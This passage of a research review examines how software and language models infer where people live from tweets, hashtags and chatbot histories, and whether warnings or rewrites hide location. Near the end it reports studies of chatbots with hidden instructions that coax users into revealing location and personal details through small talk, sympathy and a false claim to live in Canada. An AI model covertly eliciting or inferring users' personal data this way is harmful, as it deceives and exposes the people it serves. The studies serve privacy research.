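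These results are impressive for software that has only a few words to go on, but some are easier to achieve than they look, because the attacker already knows the state and tweets cluster in big cities. The researchers don't report how often guessing the biggest city would be right. Some place names also slipped through the filter as fragments or nicknames, such as "des" from Des Moines and "pdx" for Portland. Other top words, such as "temperature" in Iowa and "police", "block" and "medical" in Oregon, look as if they came from automated weather and emergency feeds. The study is good evidence that leaving out place names doesn't reliably hide a location, but its percentages may not apply to tweets written by careful people.

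### Other people make a word revealing

In the invented example, the attacker can link "badgers" to Madison only because other people in Madison used the word and shared their location. If fans in Milwaukee began using it just as often, the word would no longer distinguish the two cities, even though the tweet hadn't changed.

A writer therefore can't tell by rereading a message whether a word gives away their location. They would need to know how often people elsewhere use the word, and sometimes how often those people are using it that day. A student who writes "Another semester" has no reason to suspect the phrase is more common in one town than in the rest of the state. Even a careful writer has this problem, because less careful people supply the information that makes the word revealing.

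*Tagvisor* (Zhang, Humbert and colleagues, 2018) found the same effect with Instagram hashtags, at a much finer level of detail. Its software guessed which venue someone had posted from, out of 498 in New York, 268 in Los Angeles and 141 in London. It was right for 70% to 76% of posts when trained on earlier posts by the same users, and for 56% to 62% when trained only on other people's posts. Always guessing the most popular venue would have been right about 5% of the time. The software correctly placed one post, with hashtags including #music, #soul, #fujifilm and #pancakesandwhiskey, at the Highline Ballroom, a New York music venue.

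Unlike Rusert and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues didn't remove hashtags that contain place names, so some venues were probably easy to guess. They also included only venues with at least 50 check-ins, which gave the software plenty of examples to learn from.

### Deleting the word or adding a decoy

Software that can find the revealing word can also suggest edits to hide the location. Rusert and colleagues tried three changes on the Iowa tweets: deleting the word that Jasoos had relied on, adding a word that points to another city, and doing both. They then counted how many wrong cities Jasoos and standard Naive Bayes each ranked above the right one.

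| Change to the tweet | Median number of wrong cities ranked higher by Jasoos | Same figure for standard Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 96 |
| Delete the word | 34 | 91 |
| Add a decoy | 34 | 119 |
| Both | 35 | 114 |

Deletion works well against Jasoos because Jasoos relies on a single word. Standard Naive Bayes uses all the words, so it still has the rest after a deletion and even becomes slightly more accurate, but it was so inaccurate to begin with that this resistance hardly matters in practice. Adding a decoy works against both. An attacker whose software is accurate and uses the whole message would be more worrying. Rusert and colleagues also built a neural network that matched Jasoos's accuracy on Iowa tweets while guessing for more than twice as many of them, but they didn't test the three changes against it.

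They propose a system that would warn users about revealing words as they write. Zhang and colleagues designed one, called Tagvisor, to run on the user's device. It checks whether its own classifier can guess the venue from the hashtags, and if so, suggests similar hashtags that lead to a wrong guess. In New York, changing at most two hashtags reduced the classifier's accuracy from 70% to 3.8%. But Tagvisor chose the changes by testing them on the same classifier the attacker used, so they might work less well against a different one.

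Tagvisor has an advantage over the Turkish tool because it compares its guess with the user's actual location. It would not warn someone in Ankara who writes about missing Izmir, unless another word pointed to Ankara. But Tagvisor needs access to the user's location for this comparison.

Priedhorsky and colleagues had earlier given users three pieces of advice, based on a study of 13 million geotagged tweets from around the world:

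- Name places only at the level of a state or country, or not at all.
- Avoid languages that people speak only in a small area.
- For the most privacy, mention decoy places.

The first claim has good support. In the tweets that their software located best, place names supplied 83% of the evidence, though that figure also counts names in the user's profile. Han and colleagues also found in 2014 that accuracy fell sharply when they removed place names. A warning based on a gazetteer would therefore catch many of the strongest cues but miss those that aren't place names.

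The second piece of advice is accurate but hard to act on. Dutch words were a strong clue to location in the study by Priedhorsky and colleagues, and Han and colleagues found that people who tweet in Indonesian are easier to locate than people who tweet in English. The person who complained in Turkish about being bored at home therefore narrowed down their location just by using Turkish, and could avoid this only by writing to their friends in another language. The third has some support from Rusert's later experiment, but it requires people to put misleading words in their own messages. Priedhorsky and colleagues derived all three from their data and didn't test whether users could follow them. They also warn that if many people followed the advice, tweets would become less useful for tracking disease.

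### Carrying a word list to another medium

Han and colleagues published their list of location-indicative words in 2014 so that privacy-conscious users could avoid using those words. Such a list can stay useful for some time. Their model, trained on words from older tweets, predicted the right city for 28% of users from the same period and 27% of users more than a year later. But a fixed list can't include next month's festival hashtag, or show that "nationals" points to Knoxville in August but to no particular place in October.

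A list of location words made from tweets may also fail outside Twitter. *A Comparative Analysis of Content-based Geolocation in Blogs and Tweets* (2018) found large differences between the words that indicate location in tweets and in blogs. For New York, these words included "brooklyn" and "ny" on Twitter, and "headlines" and "provision" in blogs. Requests to a chatbot differ from both, so the list could easily miss words that reveal a location there and flag harmless ones.

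The second premise of the argument for chat warnings is that software can recognise the cue from the message. This therefore holds more often for statistical detectors than for word lists. But a statistical detector needs recent messages of the same kind from people whose location is known. Jasoos's same-day model also learned partly from tweets that other people posted after the one being located, and a detector that warns before sending can't use later messages.

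## Whether people notice location cues and can remove them

The argument for warning chat users depends on the premise that writers disclose their location without noticing. Yavuz and Abul took this premise from an earlier study by Weidemann. According to their summary, people who work with geographic data know the risks of social networks, but the general public usually doesn't. This claim is about general knowledge, and someone may know that posts can reveal locations but still miss the clue in the message they are typing.

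### Why a writer might miss a cue

One explanation is that people focus on a message's purpose. Someone writing an apology to a manager checks whether it sounds sorry enough, not whether a detail such as a ferry hints at their location. *Towards Understanding Location Privacy Awareness on Geo-Social Networks* (Alrayes and Abdelmoty, 2017) applies this idea to Foursquare check-ins. A user picks a place, adds a comment, photo or friend, and then sees a short summary of their visits there. None of these steps requires the user to think about their other check-ins, so they see only a small part of the location history they are building up.

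Alrayes and Abdelmoty surveyed 186 people about check-ins and tagged posts. 88% knew that somebody could guess where they live from such data, but only 37% knew that others could tell where they were at any given time. This fits an explanation based on attention, because a record of someone's movements builds up through many small tasks, none of which is about the record. But the survey didn't vary what people were paying attention to, and it didn't ask about ordinary sentences.

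A cue may also be too familiar to notice. People in Istanbul hear "the Asian side" every day, and everyone they know understands it, so they may not notice that it reveals their city. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it for location cues. A test would have to compare how well people spot the cues in their own messages with how well strangers from elsewhere spot the same cues.

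A cue's strength also depends on other people's data, which the writer can't see, as with "badgers" and Madison. In *Sherlock Holmes's Evil Twin*, Friedland, Maier and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to hide that they are in Paris. That person probably knows not to post a photo of the Eiffel Tower, but may post one without landmarks that shows a friend who has just announced his location on Twitter. Friedland and colleagues think people are extremely unlikely to consider this, but they didn't test it.

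Warshaw, Taft and Woodruff (2016) provide some indirect evidence in *Intuitions, Analytics, and Killing Ants*. They interviewed 21 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of whom had a degree, about what companies could figure out from their online activity. Nearly all participants held one of two views. Some thought companies gather basic facts about people, such as through surveys, and then stereotype them. Others knew that computers analyse what people do online, but often expected only the conclusions a sensible person would draw. People with either view would be unlikely to expect a program to link "semester" to Ames because of what thousands of strangers wrote. However, the interviews took place in 2015 and covered companies' use of data in general.

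Finally, users may misunderstand what an assistant does with their text. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) describes some users who thought of ChatGPT as "magic" and some who believed they had their own personalised model. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that users' ideas of how an assistant's memory works vary and are often wrong. *Ghost of the past* (2024), based on 40 interviews, reports that users often recognise memory's privacy risk only after a delay, when the message responsible is much harder to find. A study of British users, summarised in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), also found low awareness of privacy risks.

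So misunderstandings are common, but that doesn't show that they cause people to miss cues. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the people with the least accurate ideas also miss the most cues.

### Can people tell what a text gives away?

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested this on 240 adults in the United States, about 78% of whom used a chatbot at least a few times a week. ("PII" means personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.)

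The texts came from SynthPAI, a collection of online comments that language models wrote as invented people, so researchers know each person's attributes without invading anyone's privacy. Wang and colleagues chose 32 comments, four for each of eight attributes: age, sex, place of birth, location, education, income, occupation and relationship status. They preferred comments that revealed only one attribute.

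Each participant did a practice question and then read four comments. For every comment, they rated how likely a chatbot was to work out each of the eight attributes, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers revealed which attribute the comment gave away only after this rating.

A participant's score was the share of the four revealed attributes that they had rated "likely" or "very likely". The average score was 0.48. Random answers would average 0.40, because two of the five options count as correct. About 8% of participants spotted all four attributes and 14% spotted none, compared with about 3% and 13% for random answers. Wang and colleagues found no link between scores and how often participants used chatbots.

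The score has a weakness, which is that someone who answers "very likely" to everything gets a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a weighted score, which gives half the credit for spotting the revealed attribute and half for ruling out the other seven:

weighted score = ½ × (1 if spotted, otherwise 0) + ½ × (number correctly ruled out / 7)

Participants averaged 0.58, again compared with 0.40 for random answers. The gap overstates their advantage, because random answers do badly partly as a result of "neutral" always counting as wrong. Answering "likely" every time, or "unlikely" every time, would score 0.50. Still, participants were not guessing blindly. The two averages together imply that they correctly ruled out about two thirds of the attributes that a comment didn't reveal, but they missed about half of those that it did.

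Participants recognised location more often than any other attribute, 67% of the time compared with 21% for occupation. Some of that success may come from a tendency to choose location even when it was wrong, since they also picked it most often when a comment actually revealed the writer's place of birth.

### How implicit the location cues were

The 67% probably overstates how well people spot implicit cues. The location comment that Wang and colleagues print is about a ghost in "Munich's Residenz", and the correct answer is Munich. A participant only had to see the city's name and assume that the writer lived there, though a tourist could have written the same comment. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes SynthPAI as a collection without explicit clues, in which a model has to rely on things like dialect and cultural references, but this comment names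 the city.

The other location comments may have been subtler, but as a group they were probably easier than most in SynthPAI, where difficulty is rated from 1 to 5. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) reports that 238 of the dataset's 338 labelled location comments (70%) have a difficulty of 4 or 5. Wang and colleagues took four comments of different difficulty for each attribute, so at most two of their four location comments could have been rated 4 or 5.

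Participants also learned from the survey what to look for. They saw in the practice question that harmless-looking comments can reveal personal facts, and every later question listed location as a possibility. Someone asking a chatbot for an apology letter gets no such help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also asked participants whether they had known before the survey that a chatbot could work out unstated facts, but they don't report the answers, which would show how far the practice question changed participants' thinking.

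The participants also hadn't written the comments themselves, which could have raised or lowered the share of cues they noticed. A writer who lives in Munich already knows the right answer, and might see the connection more easily than a stranger would. But the participants had no task of their own to distract them, and the cues were not part of their daily lives, so distraction and familiarity can't explain why they missed a third of the location cues. They may not have known what a model can infer from a few words, or they may have been careless, as people sometimes are in paid surveys.

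### Removing the cue

Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute a comment gave away, then asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that attribute, while keeping the meaning. They then tested whether a language model could still infer it from each rewrite.

They gave ChatGPT the same task with a simple prompt. They also tried Rescriber, a tool that looks for personal information in a prompt and replaces it with a placeholder or a more general phrase.

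| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using more general phrases | 12% |

Rescriber's results cover only the 25 of 32 comments (78%) in which it found any personal information, so one of its two modes succeeded with just six comments and the other with three. Its developers built it to remove names and similar details, not to prevent inference, and Wang and colleagues used it to show how little removing those details does to prevent inference.

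The participants' 28% success rate matters more for the case for warnings. They knew which attribute was at risk but not which words revealed it, which is about as much as the Turkish extension told its users. They also tried to hide the attribute, leaving only 1% of the comments unchanged. Most of the failures came from editing the wrong words. One comment began "MBA felt right" and later mentioned doors opening "career-wise". A participant who changed "MBA" to "getting my degree" hid the writer's level of education. Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which still revealed it.

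The Munich comment is harder to anonymize because, besides the city and the palace, it mentions an executed monarch, ornate halls and late tours. ChatGPT changed only the opening, to "the ghost of a famous palace", and the model could still infer Munich. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how few famous palaces have such a story. Munich is a slightly surprising guess, since the best-known executed kings, Charles I and Louis XVI, suggest London and Paris. Still, the result shows that removing a place name may not be enough. One participant did prevent the inference by writing "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and dropping the word "ornate".

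To see which kinds of edit succeed, the researchers sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Some rewrites used more than one.

| Strategy | Rewrites using it | Successful in the sample | Rough estimate for all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 74 | 36% | 18% |
| Leaving something out | 41 | 63% | 40% |
| Making a detail more general | 24 | 67% | 43% |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 71% | 49% |
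| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% | 35% |

The sample overstates how often rewrites succeed, because Wang and colleagues aimed to include two successes and two failures for each comment, while only 28% of all rewrites succeeded. The last column corrects for this by giving successes less weight and failures more, assuming that exactly half of the sample succeeded. On this estimate, no strategy works more than about half of the time. The ranking doesn't change, but the exact places of the bottom two strategies are uncertain because they are based on only 14 and 12 rewrites.

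Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy and the least successful, because it often leaves the clue in place. It can work when it happens to change the word that reveals the location. For example, the comment "Still make shakshuka like mom taught" revealed that its writer came from Jerusalem, until a participant replaced "shakshuka" with a description of the dish.

Wang and colleagues report the success of rewrites for all eight attributes together, so the rate for location alone could be higher or lower than 28%. Today's models would probably rewrite the comments better than ChatGPT did in 2025. They would also be better at inferring attributes from text that people have rewritten, so the participants' success rate might well be lower now.

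Hiding a fact can also make a text less useful, which this experiment could measure only in part. The researchers compared each rewrite with its original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Most scored above 0.9 out of 1, although successful rewrites differed more from their originals than unsuccessful ones did. But the writer of the ghost comment wasn't asking for anything. If they had wanted to know which evening tour of the Residenz to book, "local ghost story spot" would have hidden the city and made the question impossible to answer.

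### Surprise at one's own data

Studies of location histories and personal data suggest that people overlook a good deal even in information about themselves. In *I'm Not for Sale*, Boutet and Morel (2025) surveyed 99 engineering students who had taken courses in data science and AI. Of these, 96% knew that an app could get their location from GPS, and 78% knew that it could use their IP address. Students who didn't know about IP addresses might reasonably assume that a chatbot learns their city only if they type it. When the students checked their own phones, 52 found that they had underestimated how many apps could access their location.

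Boutet and Morel then let the students explore a location history and what software had inferred from it, such as home, workplace and personality traits. More than half were surprised by how much it revealed. But the history belonged to the researchers, so the students could not recognise their own movements in it.

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) did use people's own data in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. Their 465 participants installed an app that asked for access to their contacts, calendar, photos and current location, and sent whatever they allowed to a language model. The app then showed each participant what the model had inferred and why. Afterwards, participants' stated willingness to share such data had changed significantly. This suggests that they learned something from the inferences that they hadn't taken into account, though the inferences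 drew on photos and calendars as well as words.

In the study closest to chat, by Monteiro and colleagues, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users wondered how the system could have known something about them. One participant read that she might be socially isolated. She hadn't expected her earlier conversations to lead to that conclusion, though she didn't dispute it or regret anything she had written.

### Not noticing and not minding

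People can be surprised by a conclusion without being distressed by it. Monteiro's participants were comfortable with most of the conclusions, rating their comfort 4.0 out of 5 on average, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were least comfortable with conclusions they found both surprising and intrusive, which averaged 1.74, compared with 3.17 for conclusions that were intrusive but unsurprising and 4.82 for those that were neither.

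A warning is most useful when a conclusion is both surprising and intrusive, because it tells people something that they didn't know and would want to prevent. Only 23 of the 215 conclusions (11%) were both. A random selection would probably have had a smaller share, because participants picked half of the conclusions for standing out and the software picked the other half for being sensitive. The 11% also covers conclusions of all kinds, and the share for location might be quite different.

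Wang and colleagues also found that many people don't mind such disclosures. After learning what a comment revealed, participants rated how concerned they would be about including it in a chat. About 28% were not at all concerned about any of their four attributes, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four, and another 28% were concerned about some but not others. Participants were about as concerned about location as about the other attributes. The practice question may have made them more concerned than usual, but the attributes belonged to invented people, and Wang and colleagues expect people to care more about their own.

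Others worry about privacy but share personal information anyway. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) disagreed on average that their chats would stay private, and worried about AI misusing personal information. Yet 35% had discussed their personal finances with ChatGPT. In a second survey by Alrayes and Abdelmoty, 64% of the 338 Foursquare users thought check-ins could be dangerous, but 87% felt safe using the app.

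Writers overlook location cues in some messages, but it is doubtful that they do in others. People who were looking for cues missed 33% of them, even though the comments were fairly easy and named the city at least once. People probably miss a larger share when they are busy with a request and the cue is a word like "semester", and a much smaller share when they type the name of the city they are in.

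The cues people miss also tend to be the ones the Turkish extension was worse at catching. A writer who hasn't noticed a cue but wouldn't mind revealing it still counts towards *p*₁. The warning then fails at *p*₄, when they read it and press send anyway.

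## How a language model infers location from chat messages

Jasoos, the software that linked "semester" to Ames, had to be trained on millions of tweets with a known location. A language model can infer location without a purpose-built classifier or messages collected from each town. It has already learned from its training text how people write about different places, so it needs only an instruction such as "Work out where this person lives."

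*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability. In one example, someone complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers at some intersections turn right from the left-hand lane to keep clear of trams.

### From a cue to a place

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and everything in the prompt affects which piece is likely to come next. If someone asks which city a message containing "hook turn" came from, "Melbourne" becomes likely because the two terms often occurred together in the training text. Almost anything that varies between places can be a cue, including a spelling such as "colour", a currency, the name of a school exam, snow in July, or the language of the message.

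Staab and colleagues wrote further examples to resemble real Reddit comments, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) adds one from the Gulf.

| What the writer mentions | Kind of cue | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawker centres, with the words "kaypoh" and "leh" | Institution and dialect | Singapore | Staab and colleagues |
| Tickets that get cheaper at 6:30, and a commute near Stanley Park | Fares and a landmark | Vancouver | Staab and colleagues |
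| A baptism by repeated dunking, and ruins that are now half in the British Museum | Custom and history | Athens | Staab and colleagues |
| Paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea, and traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout | Price, food and road names | Qatar | *On the Privacy of LLMs* |

Some of these cues are weak by themselves. Many countries have roundabouts and industrial areas, and the price doesn't include a currency. The model can combine the cues, and researchers often help it do this by asking for a short explanation before the answer. That tends to make the answer more accurate, although the explanation doesn't always match how the model reached the answer.

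A language model can learn from an encyclopaedia article that "hook turn" is linked to Melbourne, even if nobody there has shared their location. It is weaker on cues that depend on the date. It has no same-day tweets to learn from, so without web search it can't detect that students in one Iowa town are all finishing their semester this week.

### How often the guesses are right

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments and labelled what they could infer about each writer, including where the writer currently lived. They could use a search engine for hard cases, and could see which forums people had posted in, such as one about Houston. They then tested nine language models, giving them only the comments. GPT-4's first guess at the location matched the label 86.2% of the time. It had no list of places to choose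 from, and "Ohio" didn't count as a match for Cleveland.

The 86% figure covers only locations that the human readers were at least "quite certain" about, and the 520 profiles had just 232 of these. It is therefore not the share of Reddit users GPT-4 could locate. Many of the locations were also easy to infer, since the writer had stated the location or made it obvious in more than half of the cases where the readers could name one at all. Nobody asked the Reddit users where they lived, so a match means only that the model agreed with a human reader who had more information.

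Removing place names only partly hid writers' locations. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaced places, organisations, events, dates and numbers with asterisks, and GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right. Across the five attributes they tested with the tool, it reduced accuracy from 85% to 44% where the writer had stated the fact outright, but only from 78% to 64% where a reader had to do some reasoning. The tool removed the words a careful writer would probably think of removing, but left many of the less obvious hints.

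*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* describes AutoProfiler, a later and more elaborate system built on the same idea. One of its four AI agents plans the work, another fetches a user's posts, a third extracts personal details and the fourth resolves contradictions. Using GPT-4, AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 personal attributes per Reddit user.

More complex systems don't seem to guess more accurately than a single prompt. *GraphProfiler* compares the single prompt from Staab and colleagues with AutoProfiler and a new system that organises a user's posts into a graph, running all three on GPT-4o. On the invented people of SynthPAI, the single prompt got 88.7% of attributes right, AutoProfiler 88.3% and the graph system 86.7%. However, the graph system can handle very long histories and show which posts led to a guess.

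More capable models infer attributes more accurately. In the 2023 tests, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of all attributes right, the largest got 66%, and GPT-4 got 85.5%. Today's models would probably do better on the same comments.

The evidence on recent ChatGPT models is limited. Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, asked 15 Japanese subscribers to have GPT-5.2 summarise the information it had about them and what it inferred. The model inferred a current residence for 12 of them, and eight of those 12 rated the inference 5 or 6 out of 6 for correctness. But the results don't show whether it named a town or only guessed "Japan", and ChatGPT may have used its memory of earlier chats.

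### A thousand ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested a model on private chats rather than Reddit comments, which people write for an audience. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, whom they recruited and paid through the crowdworking site Clickworker. The volunteers also reported where they lived.

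The researchers first used a language model to count how often people disclosed something personal. It flagged 428,865 of the 1,242,109 messages, or 34.5%. The largest category was job and education, with 25% of the flagged messages. "Location and mobility" came fourth with 11%, about 47,000 messages or 3.8% of all messages. Its share ranged from 7% of flagged messages in Brazil to 19% in Nigeria.

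The 3.8% is only a rough guide to how often people disclose a location in chat. The model chose one category per message, so a message about a job in Lagos might count only as a job. The classification prompt also included an instruction to assume that users' questions are about themselves, so a question about a holiday destination could count as a disclosure. The category also combines where people live with where they go.

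Volunteers disclosed information throughout their chat histories. The median volunteer's first flagged message came 14% of the way through, and on average the first half of a history contained 52% of its flagged messages.

For the inference test, Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which volunteers described themselves, such as "As a 25 year old woman". They also excluded the volunteers with the fewest messages, which left 1,057 people. They gave the remaining messages to Llama 3.3, a model from late 2024 that anyone can download, and asked it to name each volunteer's country of residence. The prompt didn't mention the four countries, so the model could name any country.

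| Country of residence | Users | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Precision here is the share of users placed in a country who really live there, and recall is the share of a country's users whom the model places there. F1 combines the two:

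F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Pakistan, this gives 2 × 0.98 × 0.53 / (0.98 + 0.53) = 0.69. F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is, so a model can't get a high score by doing well on only one of them. The study's main result is a weighted F1 of 0.86, which is the average of the four countries' scores weighted by their number of users.

The share of people whose country the model got right was a little lower, at 81%, because a wrong guess of "United States" reduces recall for the user's real country without reducing precision for any of the four countries.

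Guessing India for everyone would have scored 0.26, and a conventional classifier trained on word frequencies and writing style scored 0.52. Part of the task was easy, because most people in these four countries who write to ChatGPT in Portuguese live in Brazil. If all the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, a rule that assigned Portuguese writers to Brazil and everyone else to India would score about 0.49. The harder part was telling Indians, Nigerians and Pakistanis apart, which the model did well for two of the three groups.

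### Did the model see place names?

The result would also be less impressive if the histories still contained words like "Lagos" and "Karachi". In their introduction, Zaman and Garimella write that they removed such names with named-entity recognition, software that finds the names of people, places and organisations. But in their methods section, they describe using this software only to count disclosures, and using a separate filter to decide which messages to drop from the inference test. The filter's instructions cover age, gender, family role, religion and background ("As an Indian"), but not places, so a request for the bus times from Lagos to Ibadan would probably have stayed in.

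The methods section is more specific than the introduction, so most of the place names were probably still in the messages. Even if the introduction is right, the name-finding software processed only English messages, so the Portuguese ones would have kept their place names.

The 0.86 is therefore good evidence that deleting self-descriptions doesn't hide someone's country, but weak evidence that a model can work out the country without place names. GPT-4's 55% on anonymised Reddit comments is better evidence that it can, because Staab and colleagues clearly removed the names that their tool could find.

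### People the model puts in the wrong country

The model failed to name the right country for 200 of the 1,057 people. For 124 of them, it named a country outside the four, usually the United States (98) or the United Kingdom (15). Another ten answers were unusable. In the remaining 66 cases, it confused the four countries with each other. The precision figures imply that it placed about 60 of these people in India when they lived in one of the other three countries.

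The model was least accurate for Pakistanis, naming the right country for only 101 of 190. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that it mistook half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians for Americans or Britons. That slightly overstates the pattern, because the model got 140 Pakistanis and Nigerians wrong and guessed the US or UK only 113 times in total. But the US and UK were clearly its most common wrong answers.

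To find out why, the researchers read 200 sampled explanations the model gave for its country guesses. The model often treated technical skill as a sign of living in the West, and it tended to place people in the US if they wrote fluent English without local slang or a local currency. Writing in Portuguese prevented this mistake for most Brazilians. The model placed 94% of Brazilians correctly from the first quarter of each history, but only 81% from the whole history. Zaman and Garimella don't explain the drop. Perhaps the longer histories contained more English or more technical work.

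The model made similar mistakes about other attributes. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

Zaman and Garimella argue that such a model harms people in two ways. People whose location it infers correctly lose their privacy, and the rest are treated as someone else. For example, a company that used these inferences to decide who sees a job advertisement could leave out people in Lagos whom the model mistakes for Americans. The study didn't measure whether anything like this happens. Being mistaken for an American could also give someone in Karachi some privacy, but they can't rely on it, since another model might infer their location correctly.

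The same errors would make a warning tool less reliable for some users than for others. If the tool's model classifies fluent English about programming as American, it may fail to warn a Pakistani programmer about a message that another reader would trace to Pakistan.

### How much text the model needs

Zaman and Garimella repeated the test with growing portions of each history, starting with the earliest 5% of messages. They report that the model needed a median of 5% of the history to settle on the right country, a figure that excludes people for whom it never did. Across all 1,057 people, the model was right for 59% after 5% of the history, 75% after a quarter and 81% after all of it.

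The volunteers had sent roughly a thousand messages each on average, so even 5% of a history would be about 50 messages, or somewhat fewer after filtering. Zaman and Garimella didn't test single messages, so their results can't show how often one chat message reveals even the country.

### How weak cues add up

A model can learn much more about location from a user's chat history than from any one message because each cue rules out different places. Suppose, with invented numbers, a user could live in any of 1,000 towns and asks a chatbot for help on three different days.

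| What the user asks for | Towns that fit this message | Towns that fit all messages so far |
|---|---|---|
| A polite complaint about the foghorn at the ferry harbour near their flat | 50 | 50 |
| An excuse for arriving late after the tram broke down | 100 | 5 |
| A shorter version of a lecture they are giving at the local university | 200 | 1 |

The harbour fits 5% of the towns, the tram 10% and the university 20%. If the three are independent of each other, the number of towns that fit all of them is:

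1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1

No single message narrows the choice to fewer than 50 towns, but together they leave about one.

Real cues are usually correlated, so combining them reveals less. Harbour towns are often large, and large towns are more likely to have trams and a university. If 20 of the 50 harbour towns had trams, and 15 of those had a university, the three messages would leave 15 possible towns instead of one. A cue about someone else can also mislead a model, for example if the user had asked for a complaint on behalf of a friend in another town.

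*CAMP* (2026), which proposes masking personal details across a whole conversation, calls this problem "combination risk". It is hard to address with warnings shown before a message is sent. A tool that checks only the draft would be unlikely to warn about any of the three messages. If it also checks the earlier ones, it might warn about the lecture, since that message narrows the possibilities to one town. But the lecture is the weakest of the three cues. Deleting it would still leave only five towns, because the user has already sent the message about the harbour.

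How much accumulation matters in practice is less clear, because a few posts sometimes reveal most of the information. *GraphProfiler* tested this by giving GPT-4o only the posts that the graph system had cited as evidence. GPT-4o got 58% of the SynthPAI attributes right, compared with 87% for the full system and 5% when GPT-4o received the same number of random posts. On real Reddit histories, where the test covered only age and sex, the cited posts typically made up about 3% of the total. A small part of a history can therefore be enough for many correct guesses, but far from all of them.

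### What one conversation reveals

A single conversation can reveal a lot about someone without revealing where they live. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 conversations in which one language model played a person seeking emotional support and another played the chatbot. Each invented person had a profile of 21 attributes taken from a US health survey. The conversations averaged about 12 user messages. A language model that hadn't seen the profiles then tried to reconstruct them from the conversations.

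The model's first guesses recovered an average of 33% of each profile, and three guesses per attribute recovered 41%. Most of what it recovered concerned mental health. It correctly inferred at least one sensitive fact of this kind in 239 of the 240 conversations.

The model offered a guess about the person's region in only one of 240 conversations, and about whether they lived in a city or the countryside in only nine.

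This probably underestimates what real people reveal, because the simulated users had instructions to keep personal information private and their messages short. When Wang, Keedy and colleagues ran the same inference on transcripts of real counselling sessions, the model guessed a region for 12.3% of them and city or countryside for 21.7%. Those guesses can't be checked because the transcripts don't come with profiles. Counselling sessions with a person may also differ from chats with a machine.

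Even so, the contrast with the ChatGPT histories makes sense. Someone who writes about feeling low doesn't need to mention a currency, a bus route or a tax office, but might ask ChatGPT about all three over several months.

### Chatbots that ask for more

A chatbot can also steer the conversation towards location. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4 because they thought it would be unethical to try it on real people. One played a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out the user's location, age and sex. The other played a user instructed not to reveal any of these. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot's first guess at the location was right 60.3% of the time.

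In one of these conversations, the user is a programmer in Zurich. The chatbot asks whether people code differently where the user lives, and the user mentions being surrounded by "alpine peaks". The chatbot claims to be in Canada and asks how the user copes with snow, then about winter traditions, then about local events in the festive season. In reply, the user mentions skiing, Christmas markets, fondue and Glühwein, a German mulled wine. The chatbot's hidden notes start with a list of mountainous countries on two continents and narrow it to a mountainous part of Europe. Each question sounds like small talk, and the user never names a city or country.

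*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) measured what real people disclosed to chatbots instead of what a model could infer. The study randomly assigned 502 participants to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three language models with one of four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary chatbot. The other three told the model to ask for personal information directly, after giving a useful answer, or while offering sympathy and sharing stories about other people.

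The chatbots that sought personal information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The sympathetic chatbots worked particularly well, because participants disclosed a lot to them but didn't consider them much riskier than the ordinary ones. The researchers changed only the instructions to the model, which anyone building a custom chatbot can do.

A warning might be especially useful here, since the question distracts the user from what the answer reveals. But it would have to come from software that the chatbot's maker doesn't control, because a company that designed its chatbot to collect personal information has no reason to warn people about it.

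### Where someone lives and where they are now

All of these location results concern where people live. Staab and colleagues labelled where each writer currently lived, Zaman and Garimella asked for the country of residence, and Seki asked for the current residence. Wang, Keedy and colleagues used the region of the person's household. None of them tested whether a model could tell where someone was when they sent a message.

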